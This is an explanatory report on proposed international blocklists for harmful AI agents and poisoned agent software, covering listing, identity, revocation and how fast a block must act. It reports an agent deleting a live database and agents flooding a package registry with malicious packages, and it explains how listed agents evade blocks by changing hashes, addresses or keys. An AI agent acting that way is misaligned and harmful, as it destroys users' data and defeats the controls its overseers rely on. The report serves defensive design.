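# Shared international blocklists for misbehaving AI agents and malicious code versions

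## What a shared blocklist for agents and code would do

A shared international blocklist for AI agents would be a published list of agents and code versions known to cause harm, which organisations in many countries would check before letting a program connect, download or run. The idea comes from email, where servers have checked senders' addresses against public lists of spam sources since the late 1990s and rejected messages from listed addresses. The aim is for organisations in every participating country to block a harmful agent or code version within minutes or hours of the first harm.

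An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step instruction. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish agents from chatbots because agents interact directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site, rather than only with their user. Besides its model, an agent has a memory, a set of tools and the code that connects them. A fault in any of these can cause damage, so a blocklist has to be able to name more than one kind of item.

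A blocklist (called a "blacklist" in older texts) is a published list of identifiers that its users refuse to deal with. The list operator decides what to add and remove. A listing takes effect at an enforcement point, which may be a server, a cloud provider, a package registry (a public library from which people and agents download code) or an agent gateway (a checkpoint through which a company routes its agents' requests). The operator usually owns none of these, so the list's effect depends on how far the people running them choose to enforce it.

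### Revocation, incident databases and blanket bans

Revocation means withdrawing a credential that an agent or program uses to prove its identity or rights, and only the issuer can do it. If a cloud company cancels an access token it issued, the token fails wherever a service checks it with the company. A blocklist operator, by contrast, can list an agent or piece of code it has never dealt with, even one in a country where it has no office, but the listing does nothing until somebody else acts on it.

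An incident database records harmful or nearly harmful events so that people can learn from them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. Each record has a permanent number, a source and a quotation from that source. Servers don't check the registry before letting an agent in, and a blocklist would have helped little in many of the recorded cases. In 92 of the records, something went wrong with no attacker involved, as when a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025. The sensible remedy there is probably to fix the product or tighten permissions, since refusing that agent in other countries would protect nobody.

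Organisations can also block agents wholesale. According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare now blocks agents that act for a user, by default, on pages that carry advertisements. The rule requires no evidence about any particular agent, so it also shuts out well-behaved ones. Emergency measures can be just as broad. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that RubyGems, the Ruby programming language's package registry, closed sign-ups to everyone for four days in May 2026 to stop a flood of malicious packages. The argument for a blocklist is that it could be narrower than these measures.

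### The five steps, with an invented example

Every blocklist depends on five steps: detect, verify, publish, enforce and delist. In an invented example, a code package called tallyfetch helps accounting agents read invoices. Version 2.4.0 is harmless. At 09:00 UTC one Tuesday, an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account publishes version 2.4.1, which reads invoices just as well but also sends every password and access token on the machine to an outside address. The first theft happens at 09:02. By 10:00, 4,000 agents are running the new version, 1,900 of them in Germany, 1,300 in Brazil and 800 in Japan.

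Real attackers have done much the same. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, appeared on 17 November 2026 with code that stole cloud credentials. The toolkit still worked normally, so its users had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

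In the invented case, a security firm in Munich notices at 09:40 that a client's accounting agents are sending data to an unfamiliar address, and traces the traffic to version 2.4.1. Outsiders like this firm often make the discovery; three security companies caught the bad Microsoft releases. Detection can also take much longer than forty minutes. Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, says most malicious packages are discovered within 24 hours, and advises programmers to set their tools to install only releases at least three days old. Waiting is a defence that needs no blocklist, but it also delays urgent fixes.

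The Munich firm sends its report to the list operator, who has to decide whether it is true. An analyst compares 2.4.1 with 2.4.0, finds the added code and confirms the theft at 10:10. The check takes only half an hour if a competent analyst is on duty. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains why GitHub, the code-hosting company, does without the analyst. It imports reports of malicious packages from a shared public collection and publishes them without human review, reasoning that a queue of several days would help the attacker. This raises the risk of false positives, meaning harmless agents, addresses or code versions on the list. The share of listings that are correct is the list's precision. GitHub tries to limit the damage by capping the size of each import. If a batch exceeds the cap, the system publishes none of it and alerts the staff.

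GitHub also contributes to the collection it imports from, and more than half of the new monthly reports for npm, the main JavaScript registry, were its own reports coming back. GitHub filters these out by their recorded origin. An international list with many contributors would need to do the same, because one mistaken report that passes through three national lists can look like three confirmations.

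At 10:15 the operator publishes the entry. It gives the package's name, the version number, a fingerprint of the file (a short code computed from its contents, which changes if they change), the reason for the listing and an address for objections. Software must be able to read the entry automatically. A program can look up a package name and version in the Open Source Security Foundation's Malicious Packages repository, which GitHub draws on, and learn immediately whether a record exists. Douglas gives an example of a single record that covers two bad versions of one JavaScript package.

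Several systems enforce the list, at different speeds. The package registry in the example reads it every minute and refuses further downloads of 2.4.1 from 10:16. The cloud provider that hosts the German agents reads it every hour, on the hour, and at 11:00 it shuts down every machine running the version. The gateway in front of the Brazilian agents reads it once a day, at midnight UTC. The owner of the Japanese agents does not use the list, so those agents keep running. The reaction time, from the first harmful act until the block takes effect, is 74 minutes at the registry, 118 minutes at the cloud provider and almost 15 hours at the gateway.

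Registries vary in how quickly they remove malicious releases. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), a poisoned release of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models and has about 23 million downloads a week, was published on 21 October 2026. The release, version 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI, the main registry for Python code, for an hour and 44 minutes, and in a registry of ready-to-run software images for two hours and 34 minutes. PyPI acted faster in the Microsoft case. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, it quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes, but the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, and that took about eight more minutes to remove. In both cases the registry decided what to block and enforced the block itself. A list shared across borders and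 organisations would be at a disadvantage because it would split those tasks between them.

Even a perfect block would leave the attacker holding the credentials that tallyfetch has already stolen from up to 4,000 machines. Only the companies that issued those credentials can cancel them. After the Microsoft incident, the security firm StepSecurity warned that replacing stored passwords would not cancel identity tokens that cloud services had already issued, according to Help Net Security. The listing therefore has to trigger revocations by many issuers in three countries, or the attacker can still log in.

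The last step is delisting. The entry for 2.4.1 can stay permanently, since that file will never become safe. But suppose the operator had also listed 2.4.0 as a precaution. The maintainer objects, and at 09:00 on Wednesday the operator admits the error and removes the entry. The Brazilian gateway picked up the wrong listing at midnight and will keep refusing a harmless version until the following midnight, while invoices pile up. Enforcement points that are slow to pick up new entries are also slow to drop withdrawn ones. The Malicious Packages repository has a folder for withdrawn reports, and GitHub built its importer so that staff can undo a whole batch at once. Neither arrangement settles who would compensate the Brazilian firms.

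### Listing one agent or every copy

The entry for tallyfetch 2.4.1 is a version listing, which names a piece of code or a model version and so covers every copy of it. The 4,000 agents have different owners, addresses and accounts, but they all run the same file. One entry therefore applies to all of them wherever somebody checks the list, and to copies that nobody has installed yet. An instance listing names one running agent, account, key or network address. To stop tallyfetch that way, the operator would have to find and list 4,000 agents in three countries, then find and list an agent again whenever it restarted under a new address. The more copies there are, the more work a version listing saves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for a single family of malicious "skills", which are add-on packs that teach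 an agent a task.

Instance listing suits cases where the code is sound but one user misuses it. If a German company tells its agent, running the clean version 2.4.0, to flood a competitor with fake orders, listing 2.4.0 would penalize everyone else running that version. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, and so may deserve different treatment.

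Instance listings lose their value when agents change names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that any record of an agent's conduct depends on a lasting identity, without which the agent can return under a new one. Many agents give no name at all. Personal AI agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time, according to a figure from the security vendor Arkose Labs in Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026). Arkose sells a product for spotting unannounced agents and so benefits from a low number, but even a much higher figure would mean that these agents usually do not identify themselves. Network addresses are a poor substitute for names. On 5 December 2026 the FBI published 102 addresses linked to attacks by AI agents and told organisations to check them against current data before blocking any, because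 cloud providers reassign addresses to new customers, Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*.

Version listings fail in another way, because the attacker can change one line of tallyfetch and publish the result as version 2.4.2, with a new fingerprint. Something similar happened with ARTEX, an open-source agent program for testing computer security that criminals adopted. Its developer withdrew the original in October 2026, but the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that altered versions, archived copies and a commercial edition remained available. In early November, researchers counted over 1,600 installations visible on the public internet.

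A version number does not always identify a single file. *skills registry threat models* (2026) notes that for most agent skills, "version" tends to mean whatever the default copy contains when it is downloaded. In the LiteLLM attack, the poisoned build also went out under the label "latest", which points to a different file after each release. Listing a file by its fingerprint is exact but easy to evade, and listing by name makes evasion harder but is more likely to block something harmless.

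### What exists in December 2026

No international blocklist of AI agents appears to be in operation as of early December 2026. The closest thing is probably the FBI's list of 102 addresses, but that is a notice from one country's police, covers addresses rather than agents, and comes with a warning against applying it blindly.

More is already in place for code than for agents. The Malicious Packages repository is public, anyone can contribute, and it covers agent software that developers distribute as ordinary packages. Douglas shows that it lists a LiteLLM release as malicious. But the repository only supplies data, and others have to do the blocking. GitHub's service built on it sends alerts, and only to projects that have turned them on. The official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, can mark an entry "deleted" for spam or malware,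 but catalogues that copy the registry can choose whether to drop it.

Some systems already in use assess agents but are not shared blocklists. Arkose's product lets a business allow, monitor or block agents on its own site. ERC-8004, a protocol on the Ethereum blockchain and two related networks, gives agents portable identities and stores public feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted more than 170,000 agents registered there, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the network, had a valid registration file with at least one point of contact.

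The rest exists only as proposals or small research prototypes. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), put forward for comment in August, describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) that would collect incident reports in confidence, for learning rather than enforcement. Engineers have also begun drafting the technical pieces. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), which is about withdrawing rights at the gateways between agents and their tools, cites working drafts for agent certificates and for cancelling a user's tokens everywhere at once.

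No shared blocklist is in operation, so researchers can't measure how fast one would work or how often it would make mistakes. They can still study its parts separately, where those parts exist or where someone has imitated them, and each kind of evidence bears on a different part.

| Kind of evidence | What it can answer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Published designs | How an operator could name an agent and pass a listing on | A sound design may find no users |
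| Models of spreading code | How short the reaction time must be for a block to outrun the copies | The answer depends on the speeds the modellers assume |
| Measurements of older blocklists | How much lists catch, how late, and with what precision | Spam sources and phishing sites are not agents |
| Experiments with agents | Whether an agent stops when it loses its credentials, and whether it can copy itself | Laboratories are tidier than the internet |
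| Incident records | What has gone wrong, and whether a listing could have caught it | They give no failure rate |
| Disease-outbreak data | How delays in finding and isolating cases affect spread | People do not copy themselves in seconds |
| Legal disputes | Who has had to answer for a wrong listing | Older cases concern email senders more than software |
| International rules | Which bodies could demand reports or refusals across borders | A power on paper may go unused |

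## Published designs for identifying and listing agents

The people behind a harmful agent will try to change whatever identifier a blocklist uses for it. Some identifiers are easy to replace, while replacing others requires a government identity check. Engineers published most of the designs for identifying agents, and for sending blocklists to the organisations that enforce them, in 2025 and 2026.

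### What an entry can name

The costs in this table are rough.

| Entry names | How the listed party gets around it | Cost of doing so | Who else the entry can hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Moves to another machine, or restarts on a cloud platform | Minutes and a few cents | The next customer to get the address |
| Signing key | Generates a new key | Under a second, free | Other agents that share the key |
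| Agent certificate | Asks the issuer for another | Depends on the issuer's checks | Few, if each agent has its own |
| Account | Opens another, or buys one that has passed an identity check | From nothing to a black-market price | The owner's harmless agents |
| Code hash | Changes one byte of the file | Seconds, free | Nobody with a different file |
| Package version | Publishes the next version, or the same code under a new name | Minutes, plus a registry account | Users who rely on that version |
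| Model version | Alters a downloadable model slightly, but can't alter one that a company hosts | Minutes, or impossible | Every other user of the model |

The first public blocklist for mail servers, in 1997, targeted senders at fixed network addresses, and spammers responded by relaying their messages through other people's unsecured mail servers, as Lewis and Sergeant recount in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (2012). Agents on rented cloud machines can change addresses even more easily. IPv6, the newer form of internet address, makes listing harder because one ordinary subnet holds 2^64 addresses, or about 18 billion billion. A list operator can list the whole subnet, but that also blocks anyone else on it.

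A code hash identifies a file by its contents. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and is designed so that even the smallest change to the file produces a very different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. An attacker can therefore add a space to a comment in the code, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, and the file will no longer match the listed hash. A comment of ten random letters allows 26^10 versions of the same program, about 141 trillion, each with its own hash. The attacker can automate this and send every victim a different file.

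Model versions are also difficult to list and block. When a company hosts a model, outsiders usually can't see which version an agent is calling, so only the host can enforce a listing, and doing so cuts off everyone else who uses that version. If a model is downloadable, anyone can slightly change one of its billions of numbers to make a copy that behaves almost identically but has a different hash.

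An identifier is hard to replace only if someone other than the agent's operator controls the supply of new ones. Anyone can make new keys and files at will, but the issuer decides how hard it is to replace a certificate or account.

The kind of identifier also affects how long an entry should last. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators of mail blocklists to treat listings as temporary, and to let them expire quickly where detection is automatic and fast, since a sender who starts again will soon be relisted. Entries for stable identifiers, such as the domain names of known bad actors, can last much longer. By the same logic, an entry for a network address used by an agent should probably expire within hours or days.

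### Signed requests and registries of agents

Web Bot Auth is a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group's current draft describes how bots and agents can sign the requests they send to websites. Its editors are Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google. It works as follows:

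1. The agent's provider makes a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address where the public key can be found. The signature also carries an expiry time, which the editors recommend setting no more than 24 hours ahead.
3. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
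4. The website can then allow, slow down or block that web address, much as it treats network addresses today.

The identifier is the web address, so a provider can replace its keys regularly and websites will still recognise its agents. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless.

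A blocked agent can easily evade the block by moving to a new web address or by no longer signing its requests. Meunier and Major write that the protocol doesn't try to prevent the first because it "targets honest clients". A new domain costs a few dollars a year, and the owner of one domain can create subdomains for free, each of which counts as a new identifier. A list operator could respond by listing the whole domain, but that would be unfair if it belonged to a hosting company with thousands of customers. Under the draft, websites have no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, since most ordinary traffic is unsigned. A blocklist of signed agents would therefore have little effect on a determined attacker unless websites started to refuse automated visitors that don't sign.

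The editors also define no way for websites to share their opinions of an agent with each other, so somebody would have to add one to support a shared blocklist. They define no way to revoke a key either. If a thief steals an agent's key, the provider can only remove the key from its published set and wait for websites to fetch the set again. In the draft's example, websites may keep their copy for 24 hours.

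Other IETF drafts add more ways to identify an agent. Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's HTTP working group in February whether to adopt a draft that covers four. An agent could send a bare key and remain pseudonymous, point to keys published on the web, present a chain of certificates like those that websites use, or carry a token showing that someone else had delegated authority to it. The last two would be the most useful to a list operator, because each involves an issuer that could refuse to vouch for the same agent again.

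Websites also need to find out which agents exist. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a registry format, a plain text file with one web address per line, each leading to an agent's keys. Anyone can maintain such a file on any public server, and a website can load several. Cloudflare publishes a registry of bots it trusts. The format is mainly for recognising known agents and has no fields for harm, evidence or date. An operator could still use it to publish a list of harmful agents, as long as everyone loading the file knew to refuse the agents on it.

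The format matters for blocking because it could separate agents into smaller groups. Customers' agents visit websites through Amazon's AgentCore Browser service. At the time of Cloudflare's proposal, the service signed all requests with a single key, so a website could block all of those agents or none. Amazon planned to give each customer its own key. A list operator could then list one customer, but not one user within that customer's organisation.

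The more detailed draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, adds a "card", written by the agent's provider, that can give a name, contact address, purpose and expected rate of requests. All the fields are optional, though a card must have at least one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the cards in Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents from different organisations find each other, are also claims that agents' owners make about themselves, and that nobody vouches for them. Storing such claims on a blockchain, as ERC-8004 does, makes them hard to alter later but does not make them true. The survey adds that reputation systems would be slow to catch an agent that leaks private data, since others may struggle to trace the leak to it.

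The card has no field for the code or model that an agent runs. If an agent with the poisoned tallyfetch 2.4.1 visits a website, the website receives a valid signature from a respectable company and cannot match the visitor to the version listing. Version listings have to be enforced where somebody can see the files, such as at the package registry or the cloud provider, but instance listings can be enforced at the website. A shared list would have to carry both kinds and send them to different enforcement points.

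### Tying agents to their owners

Chan and colleagues propose three connected pieces of identity infrastructure. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this with car number plates, which let the authorities trace a driver without displaying the driver's name. Similarly, a service might learn only that some real person is responsible for the agent. Certification is a system for making, checking and withdrawing claims about one running agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. An agent ID would hold these and other facts about that agent in one place.

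Linking agents to people makes a blocklist more effective because a person is much harder to replace than a key. Chan and colleagues give the example of a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many fake identities to undermine a system such as an online vote. If each agent traces back to a checked identity, the list operator can block all of an attacker's agents with one entry, even if there are a thousand of them.

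China has built a similar national system. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it ties agents to verified owners and hides the owners' names from the services the agents use. The paper's writers include the system's architect and staff of the state bodies that run it. It predates the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and contains no measurements of use. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report confirming the launch.

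The Ministry of Public Security first checks the owner's identity, including with a face scan. It then sends a reference number, not the owner's name, to the State Information Center, the government body that keeps the register of agents. The number is always the same for that person at the Center and different at any other organisation. (For companies, a state register of organisations takes the ministry's place.) The owner then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential linking the key to the owner's file. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof made from the credential. The proof shows that a verified owner exists, but not who it is. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to compel the Center to disclose the reference number and then the ministry to match it to a name.

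Because one reference number covers all of a person's agents, the Center can cut them all off together without learning the person's name. Services check a new proof on each call, so an agent fails at its next checked call after the Center revokes its credential, which would be very fast compared with the designs above. But He and colleagues leave open whether placing an owner on the blocklist cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones. If it only prevents new ones, harmful agents already running would continue. The Center acts only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, although nothing technical stops it from acting alone.

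An ordinary website has much less power under this design. It sees each agent's own identifier but not the reference number that connects them, so the owner of a banned agent can register another and return. He and colleagues acknowledge that this privacy protection weakens bans and reputation systems. Blocking can also be too broad, because sub-agents, which a main agent creates to help with a task, can share its key. Nobody can then block one of them without blocking the whole group.

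Attackers can avoid the system because registration is voluntary, and services that don't require accountability can accept agents without any proof. An attacker can also pay someone else to pass the identity check, or trick them into it. He and his colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, as has happened with other real-name schemes. Because the ministry checks each person only once, a single recruit could register any number of agents. However, one list entry would remove all of that recruit's agents, so the attacker would need a new recruit each time.

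China is also introducing other rules on agent identity. In May 2026 the authorities presented seven standards, numbered GB/Z 185, that cover how agents identify themselves, find each other and call outside tools. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026) that the standards include suspending, restoring and revoking an agent's identity, and that they are recommendations rather than binding law. Lin and Zhang's *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026) reports that officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents at a meeting in Beijing in July. It is unclear whether those codes belong to the system that He and colleagues describe. Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* reports that rules issued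 on 13 November, which take effect in March 2027, encourage using a blockchain-based digital identity to check AI agents, among many other purposes.

*VERA* (2026) describes a design that can withdraw a single delegation, which is much more precise than cutting off every agent a person owns. Suppose agent C works for agents A and B, which have each given it permission to read the same files. If only A's or B's owner withdraws permission, C should keep working because the other permission still stands. If both withdraw at once, C has to stop. Neither withdrawal alone is enough to stop C, so the system has to work out their combined effect. This also has to work when A and B belong to different companies, and when the service checking C can see only the signed evidence it already holds. The design suits a compromised link in a chain of helpful agents better than an outright malicious agent,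 for which a list operator would want to cut every link.

### Looking up an entry in the DNS

An operator has three main ways to get a list to the enforcement points. The oldest uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into addresses. In 1997 the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began distributing their list of spam sources as a feed for network routers. Many network managers wanted the list but weren't prepared to take a router feed, and a DNS version quickly became more popular, according to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010).

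Suppose a message arrives from 192.0.2.99, and the receiving server uses the blocklist bad.example.com. The server reverses the four parts of the address, adds the list's name and asks the DNS for 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If the address is on the list, the answer is usually 127.0.0.2, a code rather than a real destination. A second query can fetch a sentence explaining why the address is listed. If the address is not on the list, the DNS replies that no such name exists, and the server accepts the message or checks the next list.

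The answer code can show why an address is listed. An operator might return 127.0.0.2 for open mail relays, 127.0.0.4 for machines infected with malware, and 127.0.0.6 for addresses in both groups. Each mail server can then choose which groups to refuse. Servers can also count a listing as one factor in a score, which limits the damage from a wrong entry.

The same method works for domain names. If an agent publishes its keys at badbot.example, the operator of a list at agents.example.net could list it by creating the entry badbot.example.agents.example.net. A website could then check a signed visitor with one short query. No published draft appears to do this for agents, though the necessary parts already exist.

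The delay arises because servers may save each DNS answer for a time stated in the answer, and the list's own servers refresh their data only at intervals. If both periods are five minutes, an entry can take up to ten minutes to reach a server that asked about the address just before the operator listed it. Servers can also save a "no such name" answer, so a newly listed address may still appear clean to them for a while. Levine suggests periods of a few minutes for lists of active spam sources and up to several days for lists that rarely change.

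Checking every visitor in this way also lets the list operator see some of its users' traffic. Levine notes that operators have used such queries to estimate how much mail particular addresses send. The operator of an international agent list could learn which companies' agents were calling which services, and governments and businesses might not accept a foreign body having that information.

Onyekwere's *I built an abuse database for AI agents. It's free and open* describes a small prototype of a public database that any program can query by an agent's name. The reply gives the number and severity of reports, reasons such as stealing data, and a recommendation. An add-on for servers that offer tools to agents queries the database before each tool runs. The database was empty when Onyekwere announced it.

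The prototype checks whether anyone has reported that name, but not whether the agent is the one it claims to be, so a harmful agent could choose an unused name or take the name of a well-known product. Anyone can send a report without an account. In the developer's examples, an agent with two reports gets the recommendation "caution", and the add-on's sample settings block agents at that level. If those settings work as they appear to, two false reports from a competitor could get a harmless agent blocked on any server that uses the settings.

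### Signed lists and pushed signals

The second method is a list that enforcement points download at intervals. The registry signs the whole list, so a gateway can accept a copy from any source and still detect tampering. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model* describes a prototype that works this way. Its registry issues a signed identity token to each agent. When an owner or administrator revokes an agent, the registry adds the agent to the list with a time and, optionally, a reason of up to 280 characters. The software that receives agents' requests downloads a new copy every 300 seconds by default and rejects the token of any agent on the list.

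If a revocation comes at a random moment between downloads, a gateway waits half the download interval on average to learn of it, and the full interval at most. Clawdentity's default interval of five minutes therefore gives an average delay of two and a half minutes, while a 24-hour interval gives an average of twelve hours. Shorter intervals mean more traffic. Ten thousand gateways downloading every five minutes would make 2.88 million requests a day, though most of these can be tiny. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that each client ask whether the registry has changed, so that the server can reply "not modified" without sending the file again.

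Delays also add up when one list feeds another. If an international operator publishes every five minutes, a national body copies the list every hour and a company's gateway copies the national version every hour, a new entry could take up to 125 minutes to reach the gateway. Meunier and Major likewise say that publishing more often is the way to speed up a revocation when others republish a list of keys.

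In Clawdentity's design, only an agent's owner or a registry administrator can revoke the agent, but any receiver can block it immediately at their own gateway. The recommended response to an incident is for the receiver to block the agent first and the owner to revoke it afterwards. This works when the owner is also a victim. If the owner is the attacker, revocation depends on the administrator, and the design has no way for receivers to pool their complaints.

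The third method is to send a signal as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a Shared Signals Framework for this purpose. A company that learns of a stolen session or a changed credential sends a signed notice to the other companies that rely on it, or lets them collect waiting notices. A companion specification, CAEP, defines specific types of notice, such as a notice that a user's session has ended.

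A pushed signal can arrive within seconds because no one has to wait for the next download. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* divides revocation into six steps: (1) the issuer records the revocation, (2) the issuer queues a notice, (3) the receiver acknowledges the notice, (4) the receiver stores it, (5) every gateway starts refusing the agent, and (6) no further harmful action gets through. An acknowledgment confirms only the third step. If the receiving company has eight gateways and four are unreachable, those four will keep accepting the agent even though the sender has good reason to think the revocation is complete. The paper's design therefore collects a receipt from every gateway and separately checks that no more of the agent's actions succeed.

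Guerreiro and colleagues combine push notices with routine downloads. When an operator adds or removes a registry entry, the server sends a signed notice to every website that has asked for notices. The notice only advises the website to check the registry again, and the registry remains the authority. A website that misses a notice catches up at its next routine download. The download interval is therefore the longest delay for any website that can still reach the registry, and the notices shorten the usual delay.

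The legal proposal *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives another reason to notify an agent's business partners directly. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised to act for it can remain bound by the agent's deals with people who had no notice that it had withdrawn the authority. The proposal would send each revocation straight to the partners' software, which would then refuse the agent, and would update the public registry afterwards. Even an up-to-date registry might not give legal notice to people who have no contract with the company.

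### When a copy goes stale

When an enforcement point can't reach the source of its list and its copy is overdue for renewal, a system that fails open keeps letting agents in, while one that fails closed refuses them until it gets a fresh copy. Clawdentity lets each gateway's operator choose between the two, and Onyekwere built the abuse database's software to fail open.

Suppose a registry is offline from 10:00 to 13:00, and a gateway that downloads its list every five minutes serves 1,000 agents. At 10:30 the police ask the registry's staff to revoke one of them. If the gateway fails open, that agent works until about 13:00. If it fails closed, all 1,000 agents stop at about 10:05, including 999 harmless ones. An attacker who knocks the registry offline can therefore keep a stolen agent working if gateways fail open, or stop everyone's agents in every country that uses the list if they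 fail closed. It might be sensible for a gateway to fail open for reading a public page and closed for moving money, though somebody would have to sort the actions in advance.

Under Meunier and Major's rules for signed requests, a website that fetches an agent's key list and finds the key gone must stop accepting that key. If the fetch fails, the website must keep its old copy of the list, since otherwise a fault on one provider's server would cut off that provider's agents everywhere at once. Meunier and Major also recommend a third result besides valid and invalid, called "unverified", for cases where the website can't tell which applies. Each website then decides how to treat those visitors.

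Some mail blocklists have given wrong results after their operators closed or abandoned them. Levine reports that some operators closed their lists by emptying them, so that they blocked nothing, while others listed every address on the internet, which could lead servers still using the list to refuse all mail. In another case, somebody bought an old list's abandoned domain and made it answer every query with the address of a web server, and mail servers could treat any answer as a listing. To help servers detect such failures, each list of ordinary internet addresses must include 127.0.0.2 as a test entry and must never include 127.0.0.1. A server that queries both from time to time can tell whether the list still works. An agent blocklist would need something similar, such as one invented agent that is always on the list and another that never is.

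### Adoption and attack

Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a company benefits immediately from a tool that lets it interrupt its own agents. Cloudflare wrote in October 2025 that Vercel, Shopify and Visa had implemented the proposed Web Bot Auth protocol. That is evidence that businesses will sign and check requests, but it gives little indication of whether they would refuse a paying customer's agent because a body in another country had listed it.

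Email is an encouraging precedent. Lewis and Sergeant report that more than 700 public blocklists were running by 2012, and no treaty required anyone to use them. But mail server operators had a strong reason to check the lists, because spam was landing in their own users' inboxes. A company hosting an agent that attacks strangers abroad suffers less of the harm.

National identity systems are also hard to use across borders. He and colleagues point out that no agreement exists for one country to recognise another's agent identities, and they predict that countries with strong courts will refuse requests to trace agents from countries without them. If so, a server in Brazil could not apply a Chinese entry that covers all of one owner's agents, because it would have no access to the reference number behind the entry. The international operator would have to list each agent separately by its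 public identifier.

It is even harder to judge from a design how a system will behave under attack. Clawdentity's documentation describes its signed list as impossible to forge, but this is true only while the registry's private key stays secret. Someone who stole the key could revoke every agent in the system, or publish a list that omitted their own agents. China's design relies on two government agencies keeping their halves of the identity records apart, which He and colleagues accept is a matter of law and procedure. A worldwide blocklist would also be a much more valuable target than any of these prototypes, because a single false entry would be enough to take a rival's agents offline in dozens of countries.

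## Models of spreading code: how fast a block has to work

A gateway that downloads its blocklist every five minutes will stop some harmful programs in time and miss others completely, depending on how fast they spread. The best evidence about speed comes from computer worms, which copy themselves between machines without users' help. Several worms spread around the world within hours or minutes in the early 2000s, and researchers worked out how quickly defenders would have had to react to stop them.

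In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours in July 2001. They asked how soon a block would have to take effect and how many networks would have to enforce it, without assuming a particular blocking technology. They focused on blocking because repairs had come too late. It took sixteen days for most of the servers to get a fix, and thousands still lacked one after six weeks.

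### The growth equation

Code Red looked for victims by contacting internet addresses at random. Each attempt is called a probe. The older form of internet address has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, and roughly 360,000 of them belonged to servers with the flaw that the worm exploited. A random probe therefore had one chance in about 11,930 of finding a vulnerable server. If an infected machine sends r probes a second and N machines are vulnerable, it reaches on average

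β = rN / 2^32

vulnerable machines a second. Let i be the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. That fraction grows at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The right side includes i because the worm sends more probes as it infects more machines. It includes (1 − i) because probes that hit an already infected machine add no new infections. Growth is exponential early on, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean, and slows as the worm runs out of targets. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases that spread by random contact.

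Moore and colleagues set r at 10 probes a second, so β is 10 × 360,000 / 4,294,967,296, or about 0.00084 a second. 1/β is 1,193 seconds, so an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. The doubling time of the infected population is ln 2 / β, or just under 14 minutes. It is shorter than 20 minutes because each new victim starts searching immediately.

At this rate a single infected machine grows to 3,600, or 1% of the total, in about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and to half the total in a little over four hours. Those times are averages, and luck matters a great deal at the start, because if the first few probes find victims quickly, all the later growth starts from a larger base. In 100 simulations, the worm infected 55% of the vulnerable machines within four hours on average, but the researchers could be 95% confident only that it would infect no more than 80%. To allow for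 the bad runs, they chose limits on reaction time that held in 95 simulations out of 100.

### Listing machines and listing code

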